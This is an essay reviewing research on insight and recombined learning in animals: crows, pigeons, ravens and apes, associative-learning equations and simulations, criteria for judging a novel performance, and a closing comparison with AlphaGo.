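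In *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021) tested kea, a New Zealand parrot that is very good at pulling up hanging strings. None of the seven kea chose the connected loose string more often than chance. The researchers then gave them 20 trials with a hanging string, where they could see the food rise as they pulled, and tested them again on the loose strings. They still chose at random. This counts against the idea that kea foresee the result of a pull, but it also shows that this feedback did not teach them to look for a connection.

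Feedback can't easily explain the first pull and step either, only why a bird repeats them. It also doesn't explain why species differ so much. Canaries and greenfinches can learn from reward, yet the adults fail to pull up food on an ordinary hanging string. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2010 that birds with larger associative brain areas connect an action with its effect more quickly. Age also matters. Jacobs describes young ravens that the biologist Bernd Heinrich tested. At three or four months old, they only pecked and yanked at the string. Two years later, with no experience of food on strings in between, most pulled it up immediately. They may have learned useful things from other objects in that time, or they may have matured.

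### What the species does anyway

In 2002, Alex Weir and colleagues at Oxford reported that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had bent straight pieces of garden wire into hooks and used them to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists knew that wild crows of this species carve hooks from forked twigs, but not that they bend anything. Betty's hook became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

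*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports on 18 wild-caught crows that made tools from their usual plants. The crows made 85 hooked sticks, and ten of them deliberately bent the shaft of at least some of theirs. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. The researchers later saw crows bending tools in the wild too.

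They also have an explanation for Betty's sharp bends. The stems that these crows prefer are springy, so a crow has to bend one well past its final shape. The same effort bends soft wire sharply. Betty had been caught in the wild as a young bird, and may have treated the wire as she would have treated a stem.

The match is imperfect because the wild-caught crows had already carved a hook from the joint where the twig had met the main stem, and bending only added a curve to the shaft. Betty had no hook until she bent the wire. Bending was probably not a new movement, but it is unclear whether Betty did it to make a hook or got the hook as a by-product. Rutz and colleagues note that a simple control would have helped, in which the crow had wire but didn't need to bend it. They do not rule out that Betty understood the task.

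In later work with aluminium strips, Betty developed new ways of bending them over many trials, adding a curve to straight strips and reducing the curve in those that were too bent. That is more flexible than a fixed routine. But Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, report that she sometimes tried a strip before changing it, or changed it and then used the wrong end. They thought this was consistent with a partial understanding of the task.

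Nobody knows how much of the bending is inherited and how much a young crow learns from practice or from other crows. To the extent that it is inherited, inheritance explains it more simply, with little role for learning. Rutz and colleagues now consider rooks the better case. Captive rooks have bent wire into hooks, and wild rooks have never been seen using tools to forage. But researchers don't yet know whether rooks bend materials when they build nests.

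### Performances that are harder to explain away

Chimpanzees and orangutans have reached a peanut floating deep in a tube by spitting water into the tube until the peanut rose. Natacha Mendes and colleagues reported in 2007 that all five of their orangutans did this on the first trial, using about three mouthfuls each. Feedback from seeing the peanut rise may explain the later mouthfuls, but it cannot explain the first. Neilands and colleagues say it's difficult to know whether the apes planned the solution or tried things they could already do until one worked. Captive apes certainly spit for other reasons, but nobody has shown where an ape would have learned that adding water raises a peanut.

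Rooks have solved a similar problem by dropping stones into the water, like the thirsty crow in Aesop's fable. Their history is better known, because they had learned to drop stones in an earlier experiment. Using that skill on a tube of water was new.

Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning...*, pooled 32 stone-dropping experiments on rooks, crows and jays from five articles. They concluded that the birds' performance was driven by trial-and-error learning. Ghirlanda and Lind, in a separate analysis of the stone-dropping studies, *Aesop's fable experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds*, also found no causal understanding. Both results fit well with the behaviour of the crow that kept dropping blocks too light to work.

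But most of these experiments tested which objects the birds would choose, such as whether they preferred objects that sink to objects that float. The birds had usually learned to drop stones beforehand. A bird that gets better at choosing over a series of trials is learning which objects work, which is a good reason to doubt that it understood displacement from the start. We learn little from this about how a bird comes to drop its first stone into water, and nothing about the apes.

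Tool sequences are harder to attribute to feedback, since getting hold of a tool does not move the food. In *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) put meat where crows could reach it only with a long stick, and put the long stick where they could reach it only with a short one. Six of the seven crows began by using the short stick on the long one, and four got the meat on their first trial.

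A later version added a third step, in which the short stick hung on a string. Discover's *Meet the Genius Bird* reports that one group of crows first practised each step separately, and that every crow in the group then solved the whole problem on its first try. Russell Gray, one of the researchers, said that these birds only had to "put together things they could already do". A second group had never pulled up a tool on a string or used one tool to get another. According to Taylor, those crows drew on the more distant experience of pulling up strings and using long tools. The first group's success is the closest parallel in crows to Epstein's result, and probably the best direct evidence for recombination outside the pigeon experiments.

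Epstein's automatic chaining can explain how an animal joins steps only if the animal can see the cue for its next action. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a problem whose stages were hidden from one another. A crow choosing a tool could not see what it would need the tool for, and it also had to avoid distractors, such as an apparatus that held a useless tool. The crows succeeded, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that they kept the hidden stages in mind. The parts may all have been familiar, but a crow in this test needed at least a memory of something out of sight, which the published explanation of the pigeons' behavior does not include.

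In 2018 von Bayern and another group of colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows a box with food too far inside to reach with any of the available sticks. Some of the sticks were hollow, and others fitted into them. According to the University of Oxford's *New Caledonian crows can create compound tools*, four of the crows joined two sticks into a tool long enough to reach the food, without being shown how, and one of them later made tools from three and four sticks. The university added that this does not mean the crows think as humans or apes do.

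Joining pieces may have developed from an earlier behavior. Jacobs describes captive New Caledonian crows that pushed sticks into objects and then walked or flew off with both. A crow that already inserts sticks into things could make a longer stick unintentionally, then use it like any other long stick. This explanation fits less well with the crow that went on to join three and four pieces, although by then that bird had been rewarded for joining two.

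### How much of animal insight is recombined learning

The claim that insight is recombined learning is well supported if it means that sudden solutions can come from combining skills learned separately. Epstein's experiments showed this in pigeons, and the results from crows that had practised the three tool steps separately make it plausible in a much more capable animal. Birch's experiments with chimpanzees showed that the earlier experience need not be training.

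Recombined learning is not well supported as a general account of animal insight. If Taylor is right about string pulling, the bird learns the sequence while performing it, so it has little earlier learning to recombine. If Betty inherited a tendency to bend things, learning explains at most part of what she did. Recombination is a reasonable guess for the apes that spat water, but nobody has identified what they combined.

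For more than a decade, bending looked like Betty's own invention because field biologists had seen so little of wild crows making tools. Other impressive performances may look new for the same reason. But a sceptic can always suppose that an animal had some unrecorded experience, and this is much more convincing once someone has checked, as Rutz and colleagues did.

An animal may have means-end understanding even when its solution can be traced to earlier learning. An ape may have learned from play what sticks are for, and a crow may remember a hidden apparatus that it has used before. Shupe suggests studying such performances as means-end reasoning and dropping the word insight, because psychologists who study people usually identify insight by the "aha" feeling that their subjects report, and crows can't report one. This seems sensible, and it would also direct attention to tests like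 the hidden tool stages, where the animal's history explains only part of its performance.

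## Simulations of learning rules

Several researchers have written associative learning as equations and run them on simulated animals, which is a stricter test than Epstein's mostly verbal explanations.

### How value moves back along a chain

Animal trainers have long known that a dog that often hears a click just before it gets food will start to work for the click alone. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral thing becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) built a model around it in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. They point out that standard mathematical models of animal learning left out conditioned reinforcement, and they think people underrate associative learning as a result.

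In the model, an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and finds itself in a new situation, S′. It has two kinds of memory. One is v(S→B), its estimate of how much it gains by doing B in S. The other is w(S), the value that S itself has acquired because of what tends to follow it. After every step, both change:

Δv(S→B) = α₁ × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α₂ × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Δ means "the change in", and u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, which is positive for food and negative for injury. Each bracket is the gap between what the animal got and what it expected. The learning rates α₁ and α₂, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of that gap closes in one step.

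The animal then chooses among its behaviours with these probabilities:

P(B in S) = exp[β × v(S→B)] ÷ Σ exp[β × v(S→B′)]

The sum runs over every behaviour B′ that the animal could perform in S. β controls exploration. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random, and if β is very large, the animal nearly always chooses the behaviour with the highest v.

Suppose a raven sees a stone, takes it, comes to an apparatus, puts the stone in and gets food. Let the food have an inborn value of 6 and everything else 0, with both learning rates at 0.2 and all memories starting at 0. In the first round, taking the stone leads only to the apparatus, which is worth nothing yet, so v(stone→take) stays at 0. Putting the stone in leads to food, so v(apparatus→insert) rises by 0.2 × (6 + 0 − 0) = 1.2. By the second equation, w(apparatus) also rises to 1.2.

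In the second round, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2. So v(stone→take) rises by 0.2 × (0 + 1.2 − 0) = 0.24, although no food has ever come directly from taking a stone. The value has moved back one step, and it keeps growing:

| Rounds completed | v(apparatus→insert), also w(apparatus) | v(stone→take) | Chance of taking the stone over one worthless object, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
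| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.75 | 98% |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | over 99% |

Without w, v(stone→take) would stay at 0 for ever. That simpler rule can learn a single rewarded act but not a sequence.

Enquist and colleagues show that, with small learning rates and enough exploration, the full rule produces close to the best possible behaviour. But the animal has to find the reward by chance the first time. Finding a sequence of four behaviours from a repertoire of ten should take about 10,000 attempts if every mistake sends the animal back to the start. It takes far fewer if the animal sometimes starts close to the reward, which is why trainers often teach the last step first.

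Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, which takes a sequence of five behaviours. Young ones try about 40 behaviours on nuts and stones, so there are roughly 100 million possible sequences. Enquist and colleagues simulated a young chimpanzee that occasionally stole an open nut from its mother and could usually try again after a mistake. It became proficient in about 1,500 attempts. Its success seemed to arrive suddenly, over about 100 of those attempts, and an observer who saw only those might well have called it insight, but the underlying values had been growing all along.

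The model also reproduces a mistake that pigeons make, which is better evidence for it than reproducing a correct choice, since many different rules could lead to the right answer. In an experiment by Cronin, pigeons could peck a red or a green light. Pecking red led to a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking green led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. The model predicts that the pigeons will prefer green, because blue gains value by coming just before food and pecking green produces blue straight away. They chose green about 90 per cent of the time. However, Enquist and colleagues had to assume that the birds could not tell the early blue light from the late one.

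### Apes and ravens that saved tools

The same equations can be applied to behaviour that looks much more like foresight. Mulcahy and Call (2006) reported in *Apes save tools for future use* that bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, took it to a waiting room, and brought it back to use an hour later. They also did this with a 14-hour delay. Before the tests, the apes had at least eleven training trials with a tube tool and at least five with a hook tool.

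Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens. The ravens learned to open an apparatus with a stone, and in 35 trials they exchanged a token for food with a person. They also handled other objects that never produced food. Each bird then chose between the useful object and three useless ones, and had to wait 15 minutes before using its choice. The birds picked the token 143 times out of 144. In the stone test, they picked the stone and later used it in 79 per cent of trials. They did at least as well when the delay was 17 hours. When they could choose a small piece of food to eat at once instead, they still took the stone or token about 73 per cent of the time.

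Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking the ravens were planning. First, all the birds chose correctly on their first trial, before they could have learned from the outcome of such a choice. Second, when there was no delay, they took the useful object over the small food every time, so the object could not simply have had a fixed value for them.

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study. The main food was worth 6 and the small food 2, with learning rates of 0.2 and β at 1. The simulated animals preferred the useful objects, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies. Lind attributes this to the ravens' longer training and their experience with the useless objects. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' drop in performance when the small food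 was present and their near-perfect choices when there was no delay. With w removed, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small food.

This is a good answer to the argument from first trials. By the first test, the stone and the token had already led to food many times and the other objects never had, so the ravens had a reason to prefer them without thinking about the future. In the worked example above, the value of taking the stone rises above 2 after only six rounds, which is enough to exceed the value of the small food. The long delays are also less impressive than they seem, because such learned values last. Lind compares the ravens to dogs trained to put toys in a basket, which do not forget how overnight.

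Lind argues that the real ravens did better without a delay because every correct choice could then lead straight to food. The test without a delay also came last, after many more rewarded trials, so the improvement may not show that the ravens took account of time.

The simulation matched other results less well. It underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone and how much the small food tempted them in the token test. The worst mismatch was in a control test in which apes got food for bringing the tool back, without having to use it. Real apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, far fewer than the simulation predicted. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four apes in this test never brought it back at all. Mulcahy and Call had designed the test to rule out simple conditioning. Lind may be right in replying that the link between tool and food was less clear here,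 which would slow learning, but the simulation did not show this.

The simulated animals could take an object, use it, or do nothing, but they had no separate behaviour for keeping it until it was needed. Lind assumed that the real animals already had such everyday skills. But an ape had to carry its tool out of the room and back, and the ravens hid theirs, which Kabadayi and Osvath say the birds had never done with these objects before. Keeping the tool for later is arguably the part of the performance that looks most like planning.

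Lind mainly concludes that one cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of both studies. Elsewhere Lind goes further and writes that the case for a special planning mechanism "has little support". The simulation supports only the weaker claim. It shows that a rule without foresight could have produced most of the choices, but not that the apes and ravens used such a rule.

Voudouris, Cheke and Halina discuss two models of food-hiding birds in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. In one model, the bird replays past experiences in its mind, while in the other it only links places and times with states such as hunger. They report that both models matched the behaviour of real birds, though at most one can be the right account of what the birds do.

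Comparing simulations more closely with individual animals could help. Voudouris and colleagues describe a study of cockatoos opening a puzzle box. The researchers fed each bird's sequence of actions into several learning algorithms to see which best matched its progress. In *The Pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman found that a simple associative model closely fitted pigeons' choices as they learned to sort pictures into categories.

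In 2021, Lind and Vinken applied the approach to a wider range of tests, asking whether associative learning could be the general process behind intelligent behaviour in animals. Lind and Jon-And (2025) report in *Sequences and animal intelligence* that such models now reproduce patterns in tool use, planning, social learning and memory for hidden food. Reproducing more patterns makes the rule more credible as a general explanation, though each result still shows only that the rule could produce the behaviour.

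The planning studies also provide little evidence about recombination, because the animals had learned to take the tool and use it as one sequence, and the tests inserted a delay between the two steps. Lind admits that the model cannot reorganize information internally, and Maier thought insight consisted of such reorganization.

### Simulated pigeons with the parts already learned

Epstein's pigeons are a more direct test, because they had learned the parts of the solution separately. *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon* (Colin and Belpaeme, 2019) recreates the box-and-banana problem on a ten-by-ten grid, with each square representing about 4 centimetres. The simulated pigeon covers nine squares, the box four, and the green spot and yellow banana one each. The pigeon can walk or peck in four directions and jump on or off the box. Pecking the box pushes it away from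 the pigeon in a partly random direction.

Two neural networks did the learning. One, the actor, chose the actions from an image of the whole grid. The other, the critic, estimated V(S), the reward still to come from the current situation S. After each action, the program computed an error:

δ = R + γ × V(S′) − V(S)

R is the reward just received, which was 10 for success and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9, so later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than the critic estimated, so the program raises the estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. This is close to the rule of Enquist and colleagues, with V corresponding to their w.

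The simulated pigeons practised pushing the box to the spot from increasing distances, and climbing a fixed box to peck the banana. They also had sessions in which pushing earned no reward. Colin and Belpaeme then gave three groups of 20 the full problem repeatedly, with the box and banana in random places, and let them keep learning. One group had practised until it succeeded at 90 per cent of the training tasks within 50 time steps. Another had practised for a further 150,000 steps, and the third had no training.

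Both trained groups learned the full problem much faster than the untrained one, but the group with extra practice did worse on average than the other trained group. Many of the overtrained pigeons got stuck for a while before improving rapidly, and some took much longer than others. Colin and Belpaeme had expected this because of overfitting, in which a network becomes so closely adjusted to its training tasks that it performs badly on new ones. They compare the overtrained pigeons to people who get stuck on a problem because they keep applying a familiar method.

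Few of the simulated pigeons solved the problem on their first try, and they did not solve it as quickly or directly as most of Epstein's fully trained birds had. They needed a good deal of trial and error on the test itself, even though their version was simpler. Their progress was sudden only compared with learning from scratch.

Colin and Belpaeme suspect that the networks had difficulty learning to treat the yellow banana like the green spot, and that the rest of the solution would follow once they did. They could not confirm this by looking inside the networks. If they are right, the simulation failed at the same step that Epstein's group could not explain, which was why the birds pushed towards the banana at all. Real pigeons also had years of experience moving among objects before the experiment, while the networks started with none.

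So learning the parts did not guarantee that the simulated pigeons would combine them quickly. The simulation used one fairly basic algorithm from 2019, and another might do better. But anyone who says that Epstein's pigeons simply put together what they had learned still has to explain how they did it so fast.

### The associative learning paradox

Lind thinks researchers apply a double standard and calls it the associative learning paradox. People admire programs that learn from reward for reaching human level in video games and beating human masters at Go and chess. Yet many who study animals dismiss the same kind of learning as too crude to explain how ravens behave. Edward Wasserman, a psychologist who works with pigeons, similarly complains in the University of Iowa's *In some ways a pigeon’s peck can mirror high tech* that people are "wowed by AI" but discount associative learning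 in animals as "rigid and unsophisticated".

The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks that learning from reward can only produce simple habits, but the comparison with AI proves less than Lind suggests. The Go program that Lind cites combined learned values with a tree search, which looked ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. Lind says plainly that the animal model cannot simulate the future in this way. The program's success is therefore at least as encouraging for those who believe that ravens look ahead as it is for Lind. Colin and Belpaeme likewise suggest that their pigeons might have done better if they could first have tried out actions in an internal model. The video games are a better example for Lind, since a program can learn to play them without looking ahead.

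Voudouris and colleagues, who favour computer models, raise a different worry. To simulate the cockatoos' puzzle box, researchers had to represent removing a metal disc as a single yes-or-no variable, although the bird needed complicated movements of its beak and claws to do it. A critic can say that the simulation removed what made the task hard. The same criticism applies to Lind's simulated apes, which "take" and "use" a hook in one step each.

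Other researchers think that animals learn more than a value for each action. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, propose that an animal builds a network of what goes with what and what follows what, which it can later use for new purposes. They cite an experiment in which house sparrows learned that the colour of sand predicted the chance of finding food, the amount, and the handling time. When the food was hidden, the sparrows took account of all three. When the food was visible, they chose by handling time alone, which was sensible because they could already see whether there was food and how much. If each colour had one learned value, the birds should have had the same preferences both times.

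A defender of associative learning could treat visible and hidden food as two situations with separate values, and Lind suggests making the model depend on context. That would work for the sparrows only if they had learned enough about each situation separately.

Maier's rats are harder for the value rule to explain, because they usually found their way back to the table where they had just eaten. In the equations of Enquist and colleagues, v(S→B) changes only when the animal does B in S. The rats had explored the pathways before there was any food, so running towards the right table should have had no more value than running towards the wrong one. Unless something about the food table was noticeable from the point of choice, the rule as written predicts that they would choose at random. A rat with a map of the pathways would only need to add the food to it. The map would still come entirely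 from the rat's earlier experience, but the rat could use it to find a route it had never been rewarded for taking.

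## What should count as a new performance

Maier's rats used what they had learned on other occasions to find a route that nobody had rewarded them for taking. Whether that route was new depends on what we compare it with. In *Evolved to adapt*, Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem (2015) count an animal's behaviour as creative if that individual has never produced it or been exposed to it, and if a tendency to behave that way would help the animal on average. They note that nearly all creative sequences consist of parts the animal already knew, and they deliberately leave the mental process out of the definition.

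By this standard, a crow is creative if it works out for itself what thousands of other crows already do. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. The condition about exposure is much harder for a language model to meet than for a crow, because the model has been exposed to a large part of the public web. A model's idea could fail this condition even if it would count as creative coming from almost any person.

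### Four grades of novelty

In retrieval, an animal repeats a learned behavior in a familiar situation. Thorndike's cat did this when it escaped from the same box for the twenty-fourth time. A person also does this when they draw the answer to a puzzle after seeing that answer in a magazine.

In generalization to a near case, the animal applies one learned skill or rule to new material. Scarf and Colombo (2020), in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, describe pigeons that learned to order pictures of one, two and three shapes by number. The birds then had to order pairs of larger numbers that had never appeared in training, and were right 73.6 per cent of the time. Monkeys with similar training scored 74 per cent.

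Recombination joins separately learned skills or facts into something the animal never learned as a whole. The successful pigeons in Epstein's box-and-banana test did this. They also generalized, because they had learned to push the box towards a green spot and now pushed it towards a banana. One performance can therefore show more than one grade of novelty.

Finally, a component may itself be unlearned. The crows that dropped a block into the platform box without any stone training may be examples, if they had never dropped things into holes in the wild. Betty's wire bending may be another, but inherited movements are also unlearned, and few people would call them inventions.

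These grades measure how far a performance is from training, not how intelligent it is. A cat that accidentally hits a loop while scrabbling at the walls has produced an unlearned component, but an engineer designing a bridge may only be recombining learned ones. Requiring an unlearned component is therefore a poor test of intelligence.

### Six criteria and the experiments behind them

To call a performance new, we first need to know that the whole solution is absent from the training history. Its parts can be present, since almost nothing would qualify otherwise. Epstein and colleagues could be confident that the solution was absent because they had kept the banana out of the chamber whenever a bird was learning to push. Köhler could not be confident of this, and guessing is risky. Betty's bending looked unprecedented until biologists watched wild crows more closely.

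The animal should also succeed before feedback from the problem could have taught it what to do. The string-pulling experiments show why, since a crow that sees meat rise with each pull may be learning as it goes. Withholding food does not remove all such feedback. Cook and Fowler gave no food in their tests, but the bird that took 128 seconds climbed onto the box three times before it succeeded and looked towards the banana, so it had several chances to see that it was still too far away. Earlier learning could still explain an early success, as Lind showed with the simulated ravens.

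An animal that lacks one of the component skills should fail to solve the problem, as Epstein's birds did when they had never learned to climb or to push. This test helps identify where a performance came from. If a bird with no experience of pushing had still pushed the box under the banana, it would have had to get the skill from somewhere else or invent it. Similarly, Birch found that four of six young chimpanzees could not rake in food with a stick until they had spent three days playing with sticks.

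Another criterion is that the animal chooses the combination for its effect. Cook and Fowler tested this with two boxes, and Neilands and colleagues used heavy and light blocks.

The solution should still work when the materials change. Cook and Fowler's pigeons succeeded with the red box, but they took several times as long as they had with the plain one and did not touch it for the first two or three minutes. The skill did transfer, but it clearly depended in part on the old arrangement.

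Lastly, it matters whether the ability extends to longer combinations. Kolodny and colleagues point out that an animal with only six behaviours can arrange them into more than 1,200 sequences of four. For sequences of eight, the number is about 1.7 million. An animal may find a two-step combination by chance, but to find long ones reliably it needs some way to narrow the search. The relevant cases are Epstein's one pigeon with four skills and the crows that solved the three-step tool problem.

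| Criterion | Pigeons with one box | Pigeons with two boxes | Crows pulling string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training history | Yes | Partly: one bird had already solved the problem with one box | Unknown for wild-caught birds |
| Succeeds before feedback could teach it | Mostly: no food, but some looking and retrying | One bird did on its first test | Doubtful: the food rises with each pull |
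| Fails without one component | Yes, in very small groups | Not tested | Not tested |
| Selected for what it does | Cannot tell | Mostly no | Doubtful |
| Survives changed materials | Yes, but slowly | Adding a box made the pushing less direct | Poorly, when a board hid the food |
| Reaches longer combinations | One bird each with three and four skills | Not tested | No: the bird repeats one pull and step |

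Adding these criteria up into a score would make no sense. To count as new, a performance has to be absent from the history and come before feedback, and the single-box pigeons do well on both. Selecting a combination for what it does is evidence of means-end understanding, which the pigeons may well lack, but a performance can be new without that understanding.

### Whether novelty needs something more than association

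Maier and Epstein both thought that a new combination of old experience was new behaviour, though they disagreed about what produced it. Thorpe's definition is commonly read more strictly, so that a solution counts as insight only if it came from a process other than associative learning. Shupe observes that researchers in the animal literature typically argue against insight just by giving an associative explanation. Bernd Heinrich, for example, in his 1995 study of ravens, defined insight as something one can show indirectly, by ruling out learning and inborn responses as explanations.

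If insight is defined as whatever models of learning can't explain, then what counts as insight can change as the models improve, even if the animals' behavior stays the same. For example, models that left out conditioned reinforcement could not explain why an animal would choose a tool over a small piece of food, so the choice could be classified as insight until someone added conditioned reinforcement back.

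Shupe has a different complaint. When the study of insight in animals revived in the mid-1990s, researchers went back to assuming that insight is non-associative, which people who study human insight no longer take for granted. On one theory, solutions come from a series of associations in memory. People usually cannot report the steps that led to a flash of insight, and this is more typical of association than of deliberate reasoning. Shupe thinks that researchers on animals missed the change in thinking about human insight because few of them were studying insight when it happened.

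Thorpe's criteria are also too broad. Shupe imagines a tall person who has developed a stoop and now walks with a cane. The person can't reach a box of pancake mix on the top shelf, so they think for a while, fetch a chair, climb on it and knock the box down with the cane. The solution is new to them, it works, and it does not come from trial and error. In a chimpanzee, it would probably count as insight. But a psychologist who studies people would not call it insight, because the person never felt stuck, never had to see the problem differently, and had no "aha" experience.

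Shupe concludes that "insight" refers to one thing in people and another in animals. To show why this is a problem, Shupe invents the term "visi-sodic memory", which means vision in humans and memory for past events in other animals. Studying visi-sodic memory in snakes would teach us nothing about human eyesight. Shupe therefore prefers to study means-end reasoning, which human infants begin to show at around six or seven months and which researchers can test for without asking anyone about an "aha" feeling.

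This is a sensible proposal for crows, but it has one of the same problems as insight. Shupe criticizes others for assuming that insight cannot be associative, then says that means-end reasoning cannot be "merely associative" or it would not be reasoning. But an animal could learn by association what follows what, then use that knowledge to choose an act for its result. It is hard to see why learning by association should keep the choice from counting as reasoning. It would be better to test for means-end understanding with something like the two boxes, without assuming what mechanism produces it.

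### Kinds of combination

Boden distinguishes three types of creativity. Combinational creativity puts old things together in new ways. Exploratory creativity produces something new, such as a new sonnet, within a conceptual space, a disciplined way of thinking that some group of people knows and values. Transformational creativity changes the space, as the first poem without metre or rhyme might have done.

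The pigeons' solution is combinational in Boden's scheme. Her other two types, exploratory and transformational, are harder to apply to animals because they require a tradition to explore or overturn, and pigeons have none for box pushing. The scheme is more useful for people and machines, but a product's classification depends partly on its effect on an audience. Two people could reach the same idea by the same process, and it would count as transformational only for the one whose colleagues had thought differently.

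Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, builds on work by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp to sort animals by how far their combinations of concepts depend on what is in front of them and on what they have experienced. At the lowest level, animals combine concepts only to represent what they are perceiving now. For example, two species of shorebird respond more aggressively to gulls when they have eggs, which gulls eat, and to herons when they have chicks, but they may never think about either predator when it is absent. Honeybees are at the next level because they can represent food far from the hive, but only when another bee's dance indicates it.

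Other animals need no such cue. In one experiment, apes watched someone hide a frozen juice and a grape. They went for the juice after five minutes and for the grape after an hour, when the juice would have melted. They seem to have recalled the hiding without any reminder, but they recalled only what they had experienced. Danón reserves the top level, robust spontaneous recombination, for animals that can represent a state of affairs they have neither perceived nor experienced.

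Danón's main example of that level is Betty, who supposedly thought of straight wire as something that could become a hook. Betty is a weak example now that biologists have seen wild crows bend their tools. The rooks that bent wire are a better one. Danón also mentions Goffin's cockatoos. Three of the thirteen made working hooks, but none did so on the first trial, so they could have learned something from handling the materials.

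Epstein's explanation of the pigeons requires only the bottom level of Danón's scale, because each step depends on something the bird can see. A language model is harder to place. It resembles the bees in that it produces nothing until someone gives it text. But that person can ask for something that has never existed, such as a tax return for a snake, and the model can write one.

### The parity argument

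People's insights also depend on what they have learned before. In the nine-dot problem, a person has to join nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. The solution requires lines that extend past the edge of the square. The traditional explanation was that people fail because they assume they must stay inside the square, and that insight means dropping this assumption. In 1981 the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this by telling people that they had to go outside the square, and most still failed. Practice on easier dot-joining puzzles helped, which suggests that solvers need relevant skills as well as the knowledge that their lines can leave the square.

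Experience can also make a problem harder to solve. In a 1998 study, the psychologist Jennifer Wiley gave people three words and asked for a fourth that formed a phrase with each. Some puzzles included a word such as "plate", which suggests the wrong answer, "home", to anyone who follows baseball. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on those puzzles than people who knew little. The overtrained simulated pigeons may have got stuck for a similar reason.

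These results support a parity argument. We credit people with insight even though their solutions draw on earlier learning, so drawing on earlier learning cannot by itself show that a pigeon or a model lacks insight. Anyone who denies them insight has to point to some other difference. Researchers who study human insight do try to exclude solutions that people already know from similar puzzles. This mostly rules out retrieval, and researchers don't exclude people for having basic skills the puzzle requires, such as using a pencil.

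The argument is sound but limited, because two solvers may both recombine what they know and still differ greatly in what they can combine, how quickly, and over how many steps. Scarf and Colombo's pigeons matched monkeys on new numbers, but they needed well over a year to learn simpler lists than those the monkeys learned in a few months.

Two species can succeed at the same task without using the same process. The psychologist Euan Macphail wrote in 1985 that there was every reason to suppose that Epstein's pigeons had solved the problem exactly as the chimpanzees did. Scarf and Colombo disagree because the experiment recorded little beyond success. They recommend comparing errors and limits too. In a number task, pigeons and monkeys both did better when two numbers were further apart and worse when their ratio was close to one, as people do. That makes a shared process more likely, but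 nobody has comparable evidence for the box-and-banana problem.

### Killjoys and idealized humans

Much of the pressure to explain animal behaviour by simple learning comes from Morgan's Canon. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. This is a useful check on people who mistake lucky successes for reasoning. But Voudouris and colleagues point out that simplicity comes in many forms, and that Morgan did not think we should prefer an explanation because it is easy to understand. "The ape kept the stick because it would need it later" is easier to understand than the associative explanation, which takes two equations and a long training history.

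Morgan's Canon also restricts only what we may conclude so far, and provides no evidence that the lower process was at work. We have this evidence for the pigeons because the experimenters recorded and varied their training. Researchers often lack such evidence for a wild-caught crow, so they rely mainly on the Canon in the cases they understand least.

Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who studies animal cognition, defended simple explanations in 2010 against the charge that they are "killjoy". She noted that biologists are delighted when an elaborate insect society turns out to arise from simple rules, yet people feel let down when a clever crow turns out to use simple learning. She added that simple, unconscious processes also explain more of human behaviour than we tend to think. This is close to the parity argument, which holds that explaining a crow's behaviour by simple processes does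 not demote the crow if we accept the same kind of explanation for people.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has warned about the opposite error, comparing real animals with an idealized human, which he calls "anthropofabulation". A critic who dismisses the pigeons because they had practised the parts is comparing them with an imaginary person who solves problems without having practised anything. Most real people fail the nine-dot problem even with a hint.

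### The same standards applied to machines

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judged AlphaGo by the standards of animal research. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its neural networks had learned to suggest moves by training on 160,000 human games and then on millions of games against earlier versions of itself. Another had learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program followed the suggested moves through many simulated continuations and estimated how each would end. It gave extra weight to moves it had rarely explored, so that it would not simply repeat its training. It then usually played the move it had explored most.

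Halina considers this search a form of mental scenario building, which comparative psychologists often regard as one of two abilities behind insight. The other is an understanding of general properties, such as weight or rigidity, that apply to objects in any setting. AlphaGo lacked this kind of understanding. It could not adjust to the rule in Tibetan Go that gives a player extra points for occupying all four corners of the board, although human players can.

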